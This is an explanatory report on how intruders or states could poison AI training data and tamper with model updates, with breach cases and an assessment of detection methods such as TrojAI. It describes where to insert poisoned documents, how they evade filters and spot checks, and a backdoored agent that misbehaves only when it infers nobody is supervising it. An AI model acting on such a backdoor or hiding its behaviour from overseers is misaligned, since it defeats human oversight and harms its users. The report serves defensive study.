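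Labelling vendors seem well suited to the same scheme because they hire many people for remote, temporary work, and Mercor uses AI to screen and interview applicants. But labellers normally see only their assigned tasks, while a software engineer may have access to a company's code and servers, so a state that wants secrets would usually prefer to place an engineer. A labelling job makes more sense for sabotage, or for a worker who only wants the pay.

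The stolen Mercor files could make impersonation easier. If Lapsus$ told the truth about what it took, a buyer would get identity documents and recorded interviews from professionals whom a leading vendor had already approved. The buyer could apply to another vendor under one of their names, perhaps with a faked video of that person. Mercor says there is no evidence that anyone has used the data fraudulently.

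Subcontracting makes identity checks harder. If a vendor passes work to a local firm, the developer may not know who is doing it. An approved worker could lend his account to someone else, and the developer would have no particular reason to check because the name would be the same and the work of similar quality.

Instead of using false identities, a state could pressure a licensed doctor who already works for a vendor. She would pass every background check. Reviewing the work itself protects against both her and impostors, provided the vendor can find a competent reviewer.

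An intruder in the vendor's systems could avoid recruitment and change a grading rule directly. The software that applies the rule would then reward wrong answers from every model trained with it, and honest experts might never see the altered version. Mercor's public findings cover what an intruder downloaded during the last week of March. The company has not said publicly whether its investigators also checked for changes to training data.

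## What could an intruder do in data stores and model-update channels?

An intruder who can change the files in a developer's data lake could poison its next model without having to get past the filters that remove most web text. An intruder who controls an update channel could replace the finished model or the software around it. In October 2026, intruders broke into the AI company Fireworks twice and took customers' datasets, and a key that Fireworks had exposed led to a tampered software update at another company. Reports on these breaches describe stolen data but no altered training data. The best-known case of a state abusing trusted updates is still the SolarWinds hack of 2020, which didn't involve AI.

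### Why a saboteur wants permission to write

Storage systems usually grant read and write permissions separately. Write permission lets an account add or replace files, and often delete them. A spy who wants to copy a dataset needs only read permission. Read permission also helps a saboteur by showing him which sources the developer uses and what its filters keep, but he would still have to publish his text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it. With write permission, he can put the text directly into the store.

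An intruder can also choose where to add his documents. The filters in Graf's experiment kept only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments, but he could put his documents in after filtering. Olmo 3's builders repeated their best text up to seven times, so an intruder at a developer with a similar recipe could place his documents among the best text to have them repeated too. He could also delete accurate pages about a disputed island or reword a sentence in them, whereas a web publisher can change only his own pages.

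Sabotage moves far less data than theft. Suppose a store holds 9 trillion tokens, about what Olmo 3's builders had to choose from, and an intruder adds the 250 documents from Souly's experiment with gibberish backdoors. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token:

- Whole store: 9 trillion × 4 bytes = 36 terabytes
- Poisoned documents: 420,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.7 megabytes

Copying the whole store over a one-gigabit connection would take more than three days, and the traffic might set off an alarm. Writing the poisoned documents would take a fraction of a second. (Whether 250 would be enough for a commercial model is as uncertain here as it is for web text.)

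Spot checks would almost certainly miss the 250 documents. If documents in the store averaged 1,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, the store would hold 9 billion. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of seeing any of the 250. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the Australian-led guidance on AI supply chains, gives the size and complexity of datasets as the reason poisoning is hard to detect. It also notes that organisations often keep training data in a single place for efficient retrieval, which means one careless permission may expose all of it.

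A checksum would reveal a changed file, provided the developer recorded it before the intrusion and kept it where the intruder couldn't alter it. This works well for a finished dataset, which shouldn't change. But in a working data lake, engineers filter, deduplicate and rewrite files all the time, so a new checksum usually has an innocent explanation. An intruder could instead change the filtering program, and the developer's own software would then write the poisoned data and record valid checksums for it.

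### Microsoft's exposed storage

Write access can leak by accident, as it did at Microsoft. The company's AI researchers shared image-recognition models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, through a link to Microsoft's cloud storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. These included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords and over 30,000 internal messages.

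The link also gave its users full control, so a stranger could have overwritten the models. On Microsoft's page, the researchers told people to download a model and load it into a script, and the file format allowed models to contain program code. A tampered copy could have run malicious code on the computer of anyone who followed those instructions. An attacker could presumably have altered the weights too. Wiz, the security firm that found the link, didn't report that anyone had done either.

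The link went online in July 2020, and Microsoft disabled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. By then, its expiry date was October 2051. Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It also acknowledged that its scanner had found the link earlier and that the company had wrongly treated the finding as a false alarm. Microsoft described the exposed backups and messages but didn't say whether anyone had checked the models for changes.

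Such a check can be difficult years later. Wiz says customers of Microsoft's cloud have to turn on usage logs separately for each storage account and pay for them. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from drawing attention to such gaps, but Microsoft's advice after the incident also included turning on the logs.

Microsoft made the same kind of mistake with its PC Manager program. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes two ways attackers could have used overly broad links to replace the program's releases. It doesn't report that either attack happened.

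Storage at newer cloud companies may be harder to monitor. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a Wiz comparison of six of them, including Nebius, Lambda and Cloudflare. Only two offered logs of who had accessed stored data, and only three let a customer restrict an account to read-only access or to one part of the store. A developer using a service without access logs might be unable to work out who had changed a file, unless the developer kept its own records.

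### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI, a US company with more than 10,000 customers, runs open models for other firms and helps them train their own. It detected its first breach on 6 October 2026. The company initially said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or customers' queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). By 9 November, it was saying that hackers had got into datasets and unfinished AI models belonging to a limited number of accounts, according to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*.

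The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the intruder used that access to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program (Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes the company's notice). UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* relays a Bloomberg report that the intruder reached tens of thousands of files.

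Investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that was after money. Greig also attributes the second to cybercriminals, though UNN says nobody had identified them. The breaches were part of a wave of security incidents reported by at least 14 platforms for AI developers between October and early November. Wiz, which counted the incidents, found no shared flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all of them.

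In several of these incidents, the thieves wanted keys that let them run AI models at someone else's expense. They used one stolen key to make about 800,000 requests to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours. A thief who wants computing time has no reason to alter a dataset, but an intelligence service could use the same access for other purposes, such as altering one. It might not have to break in itself. Google's investigators described groups that specialise in gaining access and then hand it to others to resell, and a state could be one of the buyers.

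It isn't clear what the intruders could have changed. Someone who can run a program on a development machine usually has more than read access, but neither Greig nor Gil mentions an altered dataset. Fireworks' first statement was incomplete, which is a good reason not to treat an early report of "no evidence" as final.

Customers can learn of a breach days after it happens. The software company Notion says Fireworks notified it on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion. Notion used Fireworks to run models and classify data, but a customer that retrained a model there every week could have released one trained on altered data before the warning arrived.

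### From a read-only store to an update

The Fireworks breach shows that read access can lead to write access. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a read-only key to a store that the two companies used to share data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident* reports that an attacker used the key to copy records of users' coding sessions, some of which contained passwords and other credentials. The attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's internal tools and eventually obtained a credential for publishing software in Cursor's extension store.

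On 29 October, the attacker used it to replace the copy of the Claude Code extension, an Anthropic coding tool, in Cursor's store with a tampered one. The store delivered the tampered version to up to 5,000 users as an ordinary update over about 11 hours. It tried to give the attacker remote access to their computers. A key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

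TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the stolen records came from users who hadn't turned on Cursor's privacy mode, which meant their sessions could become training data. Strictly limiting who can write to a training store is less useful if the files in it contain passwords to other systems.

### Five routes to a model already in use

The extension was one kind of update channel. The table sets it beside the others.

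| Channel | Who could alter it | What the user would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The uploader, the host, or someone with either's login | A model that behaves normally until it meets the trigger |
| Adapters | The same people, and anyone who uploads a changed copy | A small add-on that does its advertised job |
| Software packages | Maintainers, or someone with access to their release system | A routine new version |
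| Retraining on user data | Any user, or an intruder where the developer keeps conversations | Nothing until the next model, then perhaps different answers |
| Refreshed retrieval index | Anyone who can publish or edit a document it covers | A different answer, often with a link |

### Downloaded weights

A downloaded model can be dangerous because of code in the file or because of behavior encoded in its weights. The danger from code has been measured better. Many models come in a format called pickle, which can run a program as soon as a user loads the file. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 downloads a month were available only as pickle files. Users downloaded these models more than 400 million times a month. The great majority are presumably harmless, and over 500 came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel, so users who routinely load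 pickle files have little reason to suspect a malicious one.

*DITTO* (2026) gives a more recent count, from popular repositories that people had created recently on Hugging Face. The site's scanner had produced results for 8,859 pickle files:

| Scanner's label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.24% |

The true rate of malicious models could be higher or lower than 0.24%. A scanner can flag unusual but legitimate code, and the Australian guidance cites 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the checks on popular sharing platforms. The sample also leaves out obscure repositories, where an attacker may find it easier to upload a malicious model with little scrutiny.

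Neither count covers backdoors in the weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safer file formats and file scanners deal only with code that runs when a model is loaded. A backdoored model in a safe format would therefore pass these checks. The counts can't show whether such models are common or rare on public repositories.

A backdoored model can spread through a public repository well beyond its first users. Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor to a popular open model and uploads the result as a version for Ukrainian legal documents. A law firm's supplier fine-tunes it on contracts, somebody else merges that model with another, and a hobbyist shrinks the merged model to fit on a laptop. Each publishes a copy under a new name. Someone who downloads the last copy sees the hobbyist's name and may never learn of the first upload.

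The backdoor has to survive each of these steps. Hubinger's team found that some backdoors survive safety training. Souly's team trained a backdoor that made a model switch to German, and it faded quickly when further training contradicted it. Fine-tuning on contracts probably wouldn't contradict a backdoor whose trigger is unrelated to contracts.

A tampered base model could also be used for spying. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites a 2024 experiment by Feng and Tramèr in which corrupted pretrained models captured the private data that later users fine-tuned them on. The attacker needs some access to the fine-tuned model to extract the data, which would be a serious obstacle if a defence ministry kept the model on a closed network.

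An intruder could also target the repository itself. In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP's AI service and used them to reach other customers' models and datasets, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). All three companies fixed the flaws. Hugging Face, a central host, was breached in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as involved, and no state took part. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

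### Adapters

Adapters are easier to share than whole models because the files are small. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), users have uploaded hundreds of thousands of adapters to public sites like Hugging Face, and people often use them after no more than a quick check. In the paper's experiments, poisoned training data reliably planted backdoors in adapters.

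An adapter can change what a model does without altering the base weights, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes. Verifying the base model's checksum would therefore not detect the change, so a user would have to check the adapter separately.

An attacker can poison an existing adapter instead of building a useful one from scratch. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes combining a poisoned adapter with someone else's clean one. The result keeps the clean adapter's skills, and the method doesn't require its training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the method had a high success rate on six publicly available adapters, though this was a small laboratory test. The attacker would still have to get people to use the altered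 copy instead of the original.

The 2025 paper also reports that about 89% of the adapters it surveyed either had no published training data or were trained directly on public datasets. This figure combines two very different situations, because users can't inspect unpublished data but can inspect a public dataset, as can an attacker who wants to imitate it.

### Software packages

Anyone who takes over the accounts of a package's maintainers can decide what goes into each new version, as happened to LiteLLM. In another case, described in the Australian guidance, a tampered version of an AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining software on users' computers in 2024. Users of a tampered package see only a new version number, and a company that installs updates automatically may not notice that the version has changed.

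This channel gives an intruder the most control of the five. A package runs on the developer's machines with the training job's permissions, which may include write access to the data lake. A tampered package could add documents to a training set as the data loads without changing the stored copies, so an engineer who later checked the store would not find the added documents.

### Retraining on user data

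Some developers train new models on conversations with their current ones, so any user can contribute text. In Hilel's experiment, a single user's votes were enough to plant false facts. A state could submit feedback from thousands of accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba-affiliated operators used accounts on that scale to copy Claude's answers.

An intruder in the store of conversations has a simpler job. The key stolen in Cursor's case allowed only reading, but with write access the attacker could have added fake sessions in which an assistant wrote insecure code and the user accepted it. Nobody outside the company would have seen these sessions before a model was trained on them, and employees might have mistaken them for ordinary use.

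Users would notice nothing when the tampering happened. They would get a new model weeks or months later, and any odd answers would be hard to trace to sessions the intruder had added.

### Refreshed retrieval indexes

Anyone with a website can alter the index of a chatbot that searches the public web. Many organisations also have chatbots that search their own files, such as contracts or maintenance manuals, and rebuild the index whenever those files change. Anyone who can edit one of those files can change the chatbot's answers without access to the model. That could be hundreds of employees, or an intruder with one employee's password.

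The user would see a different answer, perhaps with a link to the edited file. A link would make the tampering easier to trace than a change in the weights, but it may also make the answer more convincing, because an engineer has much less reason to doubt her own company's manual than an unfamiliar news site.

The Australian guidance warns that a model can also mistake part of the data for an instruction. An altered manual might therefore affect answers about subjects it doesn't cover, or make an agent take an action. If the organisation discovers the change, it can undo it by restoring the file and rebuilding the index.

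### The SolarWinds precedent

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. Hackers got into the system that builds Orion and inserted malicious code into updates that the company released between March and June 2020. They inserted the code before SolarWinds signed the updates, so the signatures were valid. The company told US regulators that it believed fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the updates.

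The hackers then broke further into only a small fraction of those networks. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims. In April the US government formally attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security firm FireEye had uncovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in of its own.

The comparison applies almost exactly to AI software packages. Customers trust the supplier and install what it sends, and the malicious release in LiteLLM's second compromise was also signed. An intruder inside a package's build system could do everything the SVR did without touching the weights.

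Tampered weights resemble the Orion attack less closely. An attacker could still send a backdoor to thousands of organisations and use it against a few, and the file-path trigger in Hu's experiment would even select those few automatically. But the code in Orion contacted the hackers' servers and waited for commands, which weights can't do by themselves. They produce text, and a backdoor in them can act on a computer only if the model is an agent with access to the right tools. Such a backdoor is also less dependable than code, because the trigger may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

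Investigation would also be harder. FireEye's analysts could read the malicious code, work out what it did and tell other companies how to look for it. Altered weights are numbers among billions of others, so analysts couldn't read them the way they read code. A customer who uses a model through an API can't compare the new version with the old one, because the developer replaces the old one on its own servers.

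A poisoned data lake could also undermine recovery, a problem with no close parallel in the Orion case. SolarWinds could issue a clean version of Orion once it had secured its build system. A developer could return to an earlier model just as quickly, but the next model trained on the poisoned data might have the same backdoor.

### Has anyone blamed a government?

None of the incidents above is a public case of a government tampering with a private training pipeline. Microsoft exposed its storage by mistake, the group blamed for the first Fireworks breach wanted money, and SolarWinds wasn't an AI developer. The Australian guidance says that earlier joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", but it names no state or victim, and "adversarial actors" could mean almost anyone. Hershkovitz claims that investigators have traced poisoning incidents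 to contractors working alongside governments, but also gives no names.

The guidance also cites 2025 research finding that around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. This figure is difficult to reconcile with the guidance's warning that poisoning is hard to detect, and the guidance doesn't say how the researchers defined poisoning or confirmed the cases. The figure also doesn't help determine whether a state was involved.

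An attributed case could still exist in a court filing or intelligence report that neither document mentions. The absence of a case from both documents is also weak evidence that states haven't tried. For an attack to become public, the developer would have to notice it, somebody would have to trace it to a government, and one of them would have to publish the finding. If the chances of these steps were 10%, 30% and 50% (made-up figures), only 1.5% of attacks would become public, and there would be about a 74% chance that none of twenty attacks did.

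FireEye discovered the SVR's operation about nine months after the first tampered update, through the activity that stealing information required: logging in to networks and moving data out of them. A saboteur could change a few files in a data lake and never return, which would leave less activity to detect. Even if the developer found the altered files, it would probably need access logs, a captured server or a leaked plan to link them to a government.

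## Can poisoned data or a backdoored model be detected?

Developers can sometimes detect poisoned data or a backdoor. They can catch crudely poisoned data before training, and researchers have found simple backdoors in small models after training. But a model that passes every available check may still have a backdoor, because filters mostly remove text that looks odd or comes from a known bad source, and anyone scanning a finished model has to search for a trigger that could be almost anything. If a developer finds poisoned data, the quick repairs are unreliable, and retraining on clean data can take months.

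### Leaving out sources and topics

The most direct defence is to leave out websites that publish propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. Tilde blocked websites on lists of known propaganda outlets, of the kind that Latvia's media regulator restricts, but still found Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining data.

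The team therefore sorted the Russian-language documents into 200 topics and deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The model's final data included 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, so the deleted text was roughly 4 billion tokens if the documents were of average length.

The sorting method, latent Dirichlet allocation, groups documents by the words that tend to appear together. It can't tell whether a document praises the invasion of Ukraine or condemns it, because both use the same words. An exiled Russian newspaper's investigation of a massacre would probably be grouped with a state broadcaster's denial of it, and the team would have deleted both. The 5% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the text the team removed was propaganda.

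The filter would also miss a Pravda page in Polish or Serbian unless its domain was on a list, because the team sorted only Russian documents by topic. And if Russian-language propaganda about the war got through, the training data would contain little other Russian text on the subject to contradict it. Losing 5% of its Russian documents seems acceptable for a company that mainly wants a model with good Baltic and Slavic language skills, but the same filter would be a poor choice for a model that people will ask about Russian history.

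### How much propaganda a blocklist misses

Tilde's leftover propaganda was not an isolated case. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how well a list of bad websites finds pages that support Russian propaganda. They took search results from January 2024 on twenty pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly harm Europe. Human coders read 2,183 of the pages, originally in nine languages, and judged that 388 supported the narrative in question.

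The researchers merged four public lists of propaganda sites into one blocklist. It flagged only 137 of the 388 pages that supported the narrative, and more than half of the pages it flagged didn't support it. Of the pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary arguing that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and harm Europe instead. It appeared in the German daily *taz*, which no sensible blocklist would include.

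Having a language model judge each page worked better. The best result was an F1 score of 0.73, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 working on the original text. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really support the narrative, and recall is the share of supporting pages that the method finds. On English translations of the same pages, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.69:

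F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.73 × 0.69 / (0.73 + 0.69) ≈ 0.71

A perfect method would have an F1 of 1. A method that flagged every page would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.18, for an F1 of 0.30. The table converts the published scores on the English translations into approximate page counts.

| Method | Supporting pages found | Supporting pages missed | Other pages wrongly flagged | F1 |
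|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 137 | 251 | 180 | 0.39 |
| SetFit (small classifier trained on the coders' labels) | 171 | 217 | 109 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-nano | 295 | 93 | 159 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 268 | 120 | 99 | 0.71 |

The precision would be lower in a real training set. Almost a fifth of the pages in this collection supported a narrative, partly because the researchers had worded about half of their searches in the propagandists' terms. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the other pages. Suppose a developer runs it on 100,000 pages about the war, and 2% of them support a Kremlin narrative. It would correctly flag about 1,400 pages and wrongly flag about 5,400, so if the developer deleted every flagged page, about four-fifths of the deleted pages would be legitimate.

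The smaller language models tended to mistake pages that discussed a narrative for pages that endorsed it. Human coders made the same mistake, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed most on matters of judgement, such as whether Russia's economy can prosper under sanctions. A developer that deleted every page supporting a narrative would also delete some honest opinions about economics.

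Checking a web-scale dataset could be affordable. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, checking all 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive would cost about $2.1 million. GPT-5-nano did nearly as well as GPT-5.4 overall and missed fewer supporting pages, so a developer could screen pages with a small model and have a larger one check only those it flagged.

However, this method finds only the narratives someone has thought to list. It wouldn't find the technical-looking documents that planted a backdoor in Hu's experiment, because those documents support no political narrative.

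### Repeated and odd-looking text

Deduplication is meant to stop a model from learning the same text repeatedly, but it also limits an attacker who relies on repetition. Tilde's version marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. This method would catch a propaganda story that fifty sites publish in the same language with a few words changed.

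Removing duplicate documents wouldn't catch a planted comment, since the comment is one paragraph on a page of original text. Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their simulation, and it didn't change how many planted comments survived. Tilde also removed repeated lines from its data, which could catch an identical comment posted on thousands of pages. An attacker could get around this by having a language model word each comment differently.

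Larger datasets are harder to deduplicate. Bergmanis and colleagues had too much English data to check for similar paragraphs, so they relied on whatever deduplication the compilers of the original datasets had done. They checked the French and German data one source at a time, so a text planted in two of those sources could have gone into training twice.

Other filters look for odd text. An off-the-shelf classifier caught all of the jumbled text in *Winter Soldier*. Tilde dropped documents with fewer than 50 words, too many digits or too few common words like "the" and "of". These rules take little compute and would remove a page of random characters, but they don't catch poisoned text written in fluent prose. They also remove some harmless pages, such as short notices and tables of figures.

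### Three remedies for planted comments

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers prepare web text. The table works out what each would probably achieve.

| Remedy | Poison it could catch | Poison it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove comments, or filter them separately from the article | Comments under other people's articles | Text on the attacker's own pages | Loses real discussion, including useful answers |
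| Give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account | Anonymous comments | Comments from fake accounts | Affects about 0.8% of pages |
| Compare copies of a page from different crawls | Text added after the first copy | Text present in the first copy | Flags ordinary new comments too |

About 3.4% of pages have comment systems, and 23% of those allow posting without an account, which is 0.8% of all pages. Giving so few pages less weight would hardly matter to a developer. It would also do little to stop a state, which can easily create accounts.

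Separate filtering looks like the best of the three because the filters would score a planted comment separately from the page around it. It should also be fairly easy to set up, because WordPress, a common program for running websites, accounts for 85% of the pages with comments. Software that recognised its page layout could separate most comments from the articles above them. Developers might want to exempt question-and-answer forums, where users' posts are the main reason to collect the page.

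Comparing copies over time requires an earlier copy, but about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August archive were new to it. On older pages, new comments are normal, so their appearance alone doesn't suggest poisoning. The method might be more useful against someone who buys a lapsed domain, because the whole page would change at once.

Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast each visitor can post and using moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Because many sites use WordPress, a change to its default settings could protect a large share of them. But owners would do this mainly to keep spam away from their readers, and nobody will change the settings on an abandoned blog.

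### What a hash can prove

Once a developer has chosen its data, it can detect later changes with hashes, which are checksums computed from a file's contents. A simplified version would give each letter its position in the alphabet and add up the numbers in a word, so "dam" gives 4 + 1 + 13 = 18. If somebody changes "dam" to "dim", the total becomes 26, which doesn't match the 18 recorded earlier.

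The toy version is easy to fool, because "mad" also adds up to 18. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. Changing one comma in a terabyte of text gives a completely different hash.

An intruder who can replace both the file and its published hash can still hide a change. A digital signature prevents this. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

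A digital signature can reveal changes made to a file after it was signed, but not false data that was already in it. Suppose a bribed expert gives a labelling vendor a false answer about drug doses, and the vendor signs the file and delivers it to the developer. If an intruder in the developer's storage then changes a different answer, the developer can detect that change by checking the signature. If the developer then restores the vendor's original file, the signature will be valid, but the file will still contain the expert's false answer.

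A valid signature on downloaded weights shows that they match what the developer released, but not that the developer trained them on unpoisoned data. Hashes take almost no compute, so developers have little reason not to use them for finished datasets and models.

### Scanning finished models

An organisation that downloads a model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up the TrojAI programme to find out whether anyone could detect a backdoor from the model alone. The programme started work in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

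The test team, led by the US standards institute NIST, built 19,264 models for tasks such as recognising road signs, classifying film reviews and spotting malicious software. It planted backdoors in about half of them. Research groups submitted detection programs, which NIST ran on unseen models with no internet connection. Each program had to estimate the probability that a model had a backdoor.

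The research groups settled on two main approaches. One of them, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, but it works best with a reference set of similar clean and backdoored models. It also became much less effective as models grew, because a backdoor changes a tiny share of a large model's weights.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected bad output. It starts with a random input and repeatedly changes it to make that output more likely. If a small addition produces the same output on many unrelated inputs, it may be the trigger. The programme's report describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger models.

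The table gives the best trigger-inversion score in some of the programme's rounds. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task and date of round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging the tone of a text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
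| Detecting objects in images, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Spotting hackers' network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models is unlikely to be luck, because if six of the 12 models had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect only once in 924 tries. But the score is less impressive than it looks, because the backdoors were easy to find. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that had to work more than 95% of the time, and the models had learned the phrases so thoroughly that their outputs revealed them. When a tester typed the first word of one three-word trigger, the model supplied the other two.

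The test team later tried the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00 in the original round, on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. But in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered most detectors' scores by less than 0.05. The result for language models still matters because an attacker may need a backdoor to work only occasionally.

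### Why language models are harder to scan

Backdoors are harder to find in a language model than in an image classifier. A road-sign classifier with ten possible answers can mislabel a stop sign in only nine ways, so a detector can check them all. A language model has too many possible outputs to check, and the defender may not know which one to look for. Trigger inversion on images also relies on slightly adjusting the brightness of pixels, but a defender can't slightly adjust a word because there is nothing halfway between two words.

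The number of possible triggers is enormous. Tilde's model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which is typical enough to use as an example:

- Possible three-token triggers: 131,072³ ≈ 2.25 quadrillion
- Time to try them all at a million a second: about 71 years

Real searches are much more sophisticated than this, but a trigger can also be far longer than three tokens, or not a fixed phrase at all. Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, and conclude that this makes traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. The programme tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and its researchers list larger models and AI agents among the subjects that still need work.

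Detection can also raise false alarms. Models sometimes learn shortcuts by accident, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, and a picture of grass can then work almost like a trigger. The TrojAI teams called these accidental shortcuts natural trojans and struggled with them throughout the programme. A suspicious result therefore does not prove that anyone sabotaged the model, let alone that a state did.

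Even a correctly recovered trigger can be hard to recognise. In a 2024 contest, programs competed to recover triggers from an image model, and 100people tried to match each recovered trigger to one of eight descriptions. When shown the triggers recovered by a TrojAI test team's program, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 3% recognised an apple, compared with about 12.5% expected from random guessing.

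Most detectors also needed tuning for each new kind of model. Many that did well in one round did badly on models from another, and ordinary changes, such as a different learning rate, could affect the results. Researchers could tune the detectors because NIST supplied example models labelled as clean or backdoored, but a defence ministry that downloads a new commercial model has no backdoored copies of it to use for tuning.

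The programme's researchers also tried their methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same methods had not reliably found weak backdoors in language models.

### Why attackers have an advantage

Because an attacker needs only one working trigger, a defender has to rule out all of them. Attackers can also practise on published data filters and models. NIST released many of TrojAI's models to help researchers build better detectors, but a state could use them to check whether its own backdoors would go unnoticed. Tonneau and colleagues restrict access to their dataset partly because somebody could use the labels to write propaganda that avoids detection.

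A backdoor can depend on whether a human is supervising the model. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment called AdaptiveBackdoor, in which an agent did harm only when it inferred that it was unsupervised. One clue was a setting that let it act without asking the user for confirmation. A tester who turned on every safeguard would have seen nothing wrong. A better test would imitate unsupervised use, with fake files and an isolated network to prevent real damage.

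Defenders who trained the model themselves also have an advantage, because they can search the training data for the cause of any strange behaviour they see. Someone who has only downloaded the weights can't do this, so attackers have the greatest advantage over organisations that use other people's models.

### Going back to an earlier copy

A developer that finds a backdoor can return to a copy of the model saved before the poisoning. This discards little work if the poison came in late. For example, a developer on Olmo 3's schedule that found a corrupt batch of ratings could go back to the pretrained model and lose only about nine days of training.

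An earlier saved copy of the model is nearly useless as a clean version if the poison was spread through the pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first one appears, on average, about 0.4% of the way through training, so almost every saved copy will have been trained on at least one. Copies from early in training may have been trained on too few to learn the backdoor, but they will also have learned little else.

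### Training the backdoor away

Further training is cheaper than retraining from scratch, but its success depends largely on whether the developer knows what to correct. Souly's team used no more than 100 examples of the right behaviour to substantially weaken a backdoor that made its model switch to German. The backdoor in Hu's largest model, however, survived post-training on clean data that didn't address it. Planted opinions seem easier to remove by accident, since ordinary fine-tuning erased most of them in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested.

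Guessing at the trigger can backfire. Hubinger's team tried adversarial training on its backdoored models, provoking bad behaviour and then training against it. According to Reese and colleagues, this sometimes taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but kept the backdoor. Recovering the actual trigger is therefore valuable even when the defender already knows that a model is compromised.

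Some methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. TrojAI scored them on a measure called fidelity:

Fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For models that were already clean, fidelity is just the fraction of accuracy the model keeps.

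On image models, a simple repair that deleted some of the weights scored 0.52. It also cut clean models' accuracy to 51%, so an organisation that repaired a clean model as a precaution could ruin it. A more elaborate method, which corrects the model's internal signals while it runs, scored 0.97 in the report's table but 0.94 in its text. The method's designers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, a collection a defender would rarely have.

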